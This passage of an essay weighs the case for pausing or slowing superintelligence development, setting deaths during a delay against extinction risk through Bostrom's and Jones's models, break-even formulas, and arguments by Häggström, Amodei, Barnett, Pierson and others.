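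He also works out what to do when nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. In this version, the developers run a new safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe has a 30 percent chance of failing the test. Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one, but usually not a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. The best plan therefore depends on the results, and typically means launching within a year or two if the system started out fairly safe and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

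This argument assumes that research will produce the burst of progress. It also requires that the system stay under control while people study it, and that its owners be willing to wait when they have the most to gain from launching. Bostrom himself raises the problem of whether owners will wait. The pause he finds most attractive is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that leads are currently a matter of months, and that nobody can say for certain who is ahead.

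He says that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It leaves out future generations and assumes that somebody can choose the launch date. Real attempts at a pause could drive the work underground or into the military, or come too early and discredit later ones. He also thinks that a push for a pause might do some good even if it fails, for instance by bringing more money to safety research.

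### "A shockingly elitist mindset"

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, was furious. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that a certain moral view would imply that it should. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the interests of future generations to later work, which there may be no time to do.

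Bostrom has replied to critics of the paper that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated morality and thinks it is worth finding out what each part implies. He adds that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now, so his older papers, which gave those future people full weight, were even further from ordinary politics. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, since the abstract and the start of the conclusion both state that it takes the person-affecting view.

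Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want. Many of them, including him, care about what happens after they die. He expects that an ordinary person would reject even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom thinks people's concern for one another roughly cancels out, because grandparents who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But this covers only concern for people now alive, and no opposing wish cancels the wish that humanity should continue.

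The calculations also leave out futures worse than death. They give life after a successful launch a positive value, which excludes a world in which a few people control the superintelligence and treat everyone else cruelly. Including even a modest chance of such a world would lower the acceptable risk.

Häggström's best objection is about consent. A heart patient decides about their own operation, and if it goes wrong, the rest of the family is still alive. He would not require everyone on Earth to agree to superintelligence, since that would amount to a ban, but he wants the consent of a solid majority. Häggström writes that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and calls this a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset". The objection concerns who may take the gamble, so better estimates of whether it is a good one would not answer it. But supporters of a long ban face a similar question,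 since they would be deciding for people who are dying now.

### The pacing debate of 2026

Häggström especially feared what would happen if Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, read Bostrom's paper. Amodei had just published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which described the dangers of AI at length, insisted on pressing ahead and ended with the words "We have no time to lose."

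By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he still opposes a general pause.

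Six weeks at 170,000 deaths a day comes to about seven million people, but a six-week delay causes that many deaths only if it makes superintelligence and its cures arrive six weeks later. One company's delay doesn't push them back that far, because its smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would set dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days. If the cures slip by the same amount, between 340,000 and 510,000 more people would die. That is still a terrible number, but the delay would save more people now alive than that, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point.

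Bostrom kept to his paper's position. In a November interview with Andreessen's firm, a16z, he supported targeted pauses and warned against needless delay. International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported that month that he still spoke of lifespans of 1,200 to 1,400 years, while stressing that the estimate was hypothetical and lacked clinical evidence.

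In his model, Anthropic's delay comes at the wrong time, before the system exists, when each month of delay adds less safety. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has given a reason for stopping earlier. In an interview that month, he argued that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being improved, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. A developer that wants to go slowly once the system exists may therefore have to pause before then, to make sure that it can still slow down later.

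## Where the two sides part

### How much risk a delay removes

A delay can save people by making extinction less likely, but other people die while they wait. For someone who counts only people now alive, a short calculation shows when the wait is worth it. Let N be the number of people alive, d the number who will die during the delay, p the chance that a launch today kills everyone, and q the chance that a launch after the delay does. Launching today costs pN lives on average. Waiting costs d lives and then, with probability q, the remaining N − d. Waiting is better if

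pN > d + q(N − d),

which rearranges to

p − q > (1 − q) × d/N.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk reduction, the fall in extinction risk at which a delay saves as many people now alive as die because of it. With 8.2 billion people and the usual figure of 150,000 deaths a day, d/N for one year is about 0.67 percent. If q is 10 percent, a one-year delay saves lives on balance when it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. At today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, the threshold is closer to 0.7 points.

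A year's delay needs a smaller reduction in risk to break even when the danger is greater, as the reply about "exactly the same people" implies. If q is 90 percent, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

The calculation assumes that a successful launch ends all death at once, that a failed one kills everybody, and that every life counts the same however long it would have lasted. Counting years instead of lives makes little difference if superintelligence would give everyone another 1,400 years, because an 80-year-old who just misses it loses about as much as a child does. But if its medicine adds only 20 years, someone who dies waiting loses 20 years, while the average person loses about 60 to extinction (the 40 they already had left plus the extra 20), so the break-even risk falls to about a third of what it was.

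Barnett has argued online about the size of p − q with people who favour a pause. In one exchange he supposed that AI had a 2 percent chance of causing extinction and that a ten-year pause would halve it, but that 8.3 percent of everyone alive would die during the pause. His opponent agreed that a pause would be bad for people now alive if it removed less than about one percentage point of risk a year, but expected it to remove notably more, a belief he admitted was controversial. In another exchange, Barnett doubted a critic's claim that a well-timed pause of five years or less could easily halve the risk by allowing far more safety work.

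The table shows what halving the risk is worth at 170,000 deaths a day. All the falls in risk are in percentage points.

| Risk now | Fall if a pause halves it | Break-even, 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.75 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.57 | 2.8 | 5.7 |

Barnett is right about his ten-year example by a wide margin, but a one-year pause that halved the same 2 percent risk would be worthwhile. A five-year pause that halves the risk is worthwhile if the risk starts above about 7 percent, and many people in the debate think it is much higher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving estimates a chance of about 50 percent that everyone dies. If he is right, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile even if it only lowered the risk to 45 percent.

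These are all guesses, and nobody has measured what a year of pause does to the risk. People who think the danger is high don't necessarily expect a pause to reduce it quickly. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants AI research to stop as soon as possible, but he doesn't think researchers are just a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he says that getting the risk very small would take many years.

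A pause could also raise the risk from something else, as Yudkowsky feared in 2000. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay gives people more time to make AI safe but leaves them exposed for longer to engineered pathogens and other dangers that a superintelligence might remove. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if AI is the largest part of it, and to raise the total otherwise. In the break-even formula, q should include whatever else might kill everyone during the wait.

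### Jones's economic model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones approached the trade-off through what people would gain from AI. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked when a society should carry on with a technology that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, AI brings much faster growth along with a single chance δ of extinction. If an ordinary life is worth V₀ and a life with AI is worth V₁, people should accept the gamble when (1 − δ) × V₁ is greater than V₀. The highest acceptable risk is

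δ = 1 − V₀/V₁.

The acceptable risk depends on how much better the richer life is. Economists often assume "log utility", which means that each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Jones (2025) reports in a set of slides that, on this assumption, people should accept up to a 33 percent risk of death, which implies that life with AI is worth 1.5 times as much as life without it. If the value of extra income drops off faster, as many economists think it does, the limit falls to 2 percent or less, because people who are already comfortable would gain little from more consumption and could lose their lives.

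This result changes if AI also improves medicine enough to halve the death rate. Even the more cautious people in the model should then accept a risk of about 25 percent, which Jones told Stanford's economic policy institute he found surprising (SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*). The limit is this high partly because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumer goods do. It also depends on treating a death from AI as no worse than a death from cancer, so that only a person's total risk of dying matters. Someone who thinks it is worse for everyone to die together would accept less risk.

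Without the medical benefit, even very fast growth justifies little extinction risk. One calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and that the value of extra consumption falls only somewhat faster than under log utility. Even then, the highest long-run extinction risk that a planner acting for everyone's good would accept is less than one in 10,000. The case for taking large risks therefore rests on the cures, so the daily deaths are the right thing to argue about.

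Jones asks whether to go ahead, not whether to wait first. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code that calculated the best length of pause. With the error corrected, some pause is worthwhile in cases where the original results showed no benefit from one.

### Whether future people count

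De Grey saw little difference between losing everyone at once and losing people at 150,000 a day. At that rate, 8.2 billion deaths take about 150 years, by which time everyone now alive would be dead anyway. His view is less strange than it sounds if the people who would have been born in the meantime don't matter. Even then, it leaves out the roughly 40 years of life that the average person would lose in a sudden extinction.

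Kaufman wants humanity to continue, but in *Not Very Anti-Death* he also doubts that ending death would be much of a gain. If Earth can hold only so many people, a world without death has far fewer children but no more people alive at any one time. People would keep their friends and have time to master difficult subjects, but they might also cling to what they learned first. Kaufman concludes that the value of defeating death depends only on how much better a year of a long life is than a year of a short one. On that view, the daily toll is a weak reason to hurry, and extinction would be an enormous loss. The argument won't console someone whose mother is dying, and it is weaker if superintelligence lets people settle beyond Earth.

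Most people are probably somewhere between these two positions. One of Barnett's critics said he would accept a year's delay for a 0.1-percentage-point fall in existential risk, allowing for the other dangers of waiting, or for 0.002 points if the deaths were the only harm. Under Bostrom's impersonal formula from 2003, a fall of one part in a billion would be enough. The critic thought common sense would also put the figure at about 0.1 points, because people care more about their children growing up than about curing old age. Barnett guessed it was closer to 1 point, noting that societies spend vast sums on health care and very little on preventing extinction. The critic replied that they spend even less on curing ageing. Barnett answered that much of ordinary medicine, including campaigns against smoking, slows ageing, though it isn't described that way. Budgets seem poor evidence for either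 view, since nobody has ever offered voters this choice.

Barnett also asks people to choose between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets a hundred years in utopia, after which humanity dies out painlessly and sentient aliens settle the planet. In the second, everyone alive has two hellish years and a painful death, but new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first, and he is probably right. But this shows only that there are limits to what people would sacrifice for the survival of the species, not whether they would wait five years for it.

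Someone who values humanity's future can still favor launching AI before it is certain to be safe. If other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should launch when the AI risk falls to about 1 percent. In Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts only people now alive, the same rate of progress means launching when the risk falls to 19 percent.

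### Whether a pause delays cures day for day

Anthropic's six-week delay will probably set AI back by only a few days, but some rules would delay it more than they appear to. If Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every improved model, Lifland expects that AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. If cures also came that much later, 18 to 26 million more people would die. The rule would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to offset those deaths.

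But these dates are for AI capabilities, and cures may take longer. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains why in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026). An AI can play chess against itself as many times as needed, but data about cancer come from laboratory experiments and patient trials, which faster computers don't speed up. Experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform a great deal else, has a similar doubt about cancer. She told Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, that language models do best where somebody can check the answer, and that much of cancer research doesn't allow this.

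Slow trials do not reduce the number of deaths caused by a pause if they only add a fixed delay. Suppose that testing and manufacturing take ten years from the day superintelligence arrives. If it arrives a year late, the cure is a year late too, and roughly a year's worth of people still die without it. A pause causes fewer deaths only if the slow work can continue in the meantime. To some extent it can, because hospitals can keep collecting data and testing drugs. Pierson also thinks that medicine has barely begun to use the AI it already has, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

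The number of deaths caused by a delay also depends on how many people the cure eventually reaches. Demsas cites American figures showing that antiviral drugs cure about 95 percent of the hepatitis C patients who take them, yet two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment. If a cure for ageing reached only a third of the people who needed it, a year's delay would cause about a third as many deaths.

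Optimists answer that superintelligence would also speed up the trials and run the factories. Amodei predicted in 2024 that AI might soon fit a century of scientific progress into a decade and cut cancer deaths by 95 percent. In a survey that Pierson advised on, most AI experts expected slower progress than the heads of the AI companies do. Accelerationists talk of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved. Tristan Harris discusses the phrase in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. His mother died of cancer in 2018, and he asks whether the technology can deliver the cure at all. If it can't, slowing it down wouldn't cause any of those deaths.

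### Other ways to save the dying, and who decides

The better options Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind for the sick include gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI that works only on medicine. Some of this already helps. Demsas mentions a trial of AI-supported breast screening in which cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. That is worth having, but it is far from ending death, which narrow AI won't achieve by itself if Barnett is right that medicine depends on the whole economy.

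Their boldest suggestion is for doctors to preserve people's brains after their hearts stop, in the hope that later medicine could revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain. If they are right, deaths during a pause would be permanent only for people whose brains weren't well preserved. But nobody has revived anyone this way, and hardly anyone has signed up. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky estimated that all the organisations offering to freeze the dead had together preserved roughly a hundred people, about as many as die in one minute. To be a substitute for superintelligence, brain preservation would have to reach most of the 170,000 people who die each day.

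Another question is who may accept the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has asked the sick or their families, whose answers would probably differ by age. A selfish person can use the break-even formula by replacing d/N with their own chance of dying in the next year. A 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3 percent chance of dying before he is 45, or roughly 0.2 percent a year, so he benefits from a year's wait if it removes 0.2 percentage points of risk. An 85-year-old man has about a one in ten chance of dying within the year, so he would need the wait to remove about nine percentage points.

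Pierson is one of the few people with a lot to gain from a cure who have said publicly what they want. She carries a mutation that gives women like her a one in four risk of breast cancer by 40. Her mother got the disease at 45, and surgeons had removed Pierson's ovaries a few weeks before she wrote her essay. Amodei was once her mentor, but she hopes for delays and wrote that she was rooting for GPT-6 to disappoint. Her essay is good evidence that fear of disease doesn't always make people want speed. It is weaker evidence that someone would give up a cure for safety, since she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon and says she would cheer if a cure were AI's only result. A patient with months to live who believed Amodei's forecast might well choose differently.

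### Whether there is time to be careful

Even someone who would gladly wait for safety may think that nobody will get the chance. Philip Goetz made this argument on a mailing list in February 2006, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel put it into symbols for him. Provably safe AI will take time X. A small maverick team could build an AI of unknown safety in time Y, and "jerks" will build a nasty one in time Z. If

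Y < Z < X,

the safe project finishes last, and it may be best to back the mavericks. Goetz (2006), in *Re: Why playing it safe is the most dangerous thing*, agreed that this was what he meant, and added that the AI built at time Z would be designed to bring about totalitarian rule.

In Goertzel's version, the mavericks have about an even chance of a good outcome because nobody can see past the Singularity. But that uncertainty doesn't justify even odds. Yudkowsky had held since 2002 that an AI would almost certainly fail to serve human welfare unless someone carefully designed it to. Goetz also had an unusual idea of a good outcome. He thought human extinction might be likely, and the disaster he had in mind was the extinction of all life. His argument is therefore useless to anyone who wants to hurry to save the people dying each day.

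Even at fifty-fifty odds, only a rival would justify hurrying. Waiting to cut the risk from 50 percent to 10 percent would be worthwhile until more than two-fifths of the people now alive had died. Goetz rules out waiting because Z comes before X, and he treats Z as fixed. A treaty that held back the reckless builders would delay Z.

People now argue about whether a leading company could do anything similar on its own. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by Barnett's company Mechanize, says that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The blogger Scott Alexander wants a global pause, preferably lasting decades, but opposes unilateral pauses. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) says that without a treaty, careful companies should keep their lead and use it for safety research at the last moment, when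 they have very advanced AI to help. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause training and resume if others don't follow. This answers much of Decker's objection, because the company risks only part of its lead. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, which companies are not used to doing.

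A successful pause might also last too long. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) thinks that AI progress depends on cheaper computing and rising investment, and that a pause would scare off investors. The writer concludes that a pause probably means an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear baffling. She compares it to someone on fire refusing to let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about superintelligence if it is so wonderful.

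Grace is probably right that a pause wouldn't last forever. Wolajacy accepts that computing will keep getting cheaper, and if its price halves every two years, a project that frightens investors today will cost about a thirtieth as much in ten years. But even a temporary pause could do great harm to people now alive. If a pause meant to last one year lasted ten, it would have to lower the risk by about seven percentage points instead of 0.7 to be worthwhile for them. After fifty years roughly half of them would be dead, though someone who counts future generations would consider fifty years a negligible delay.
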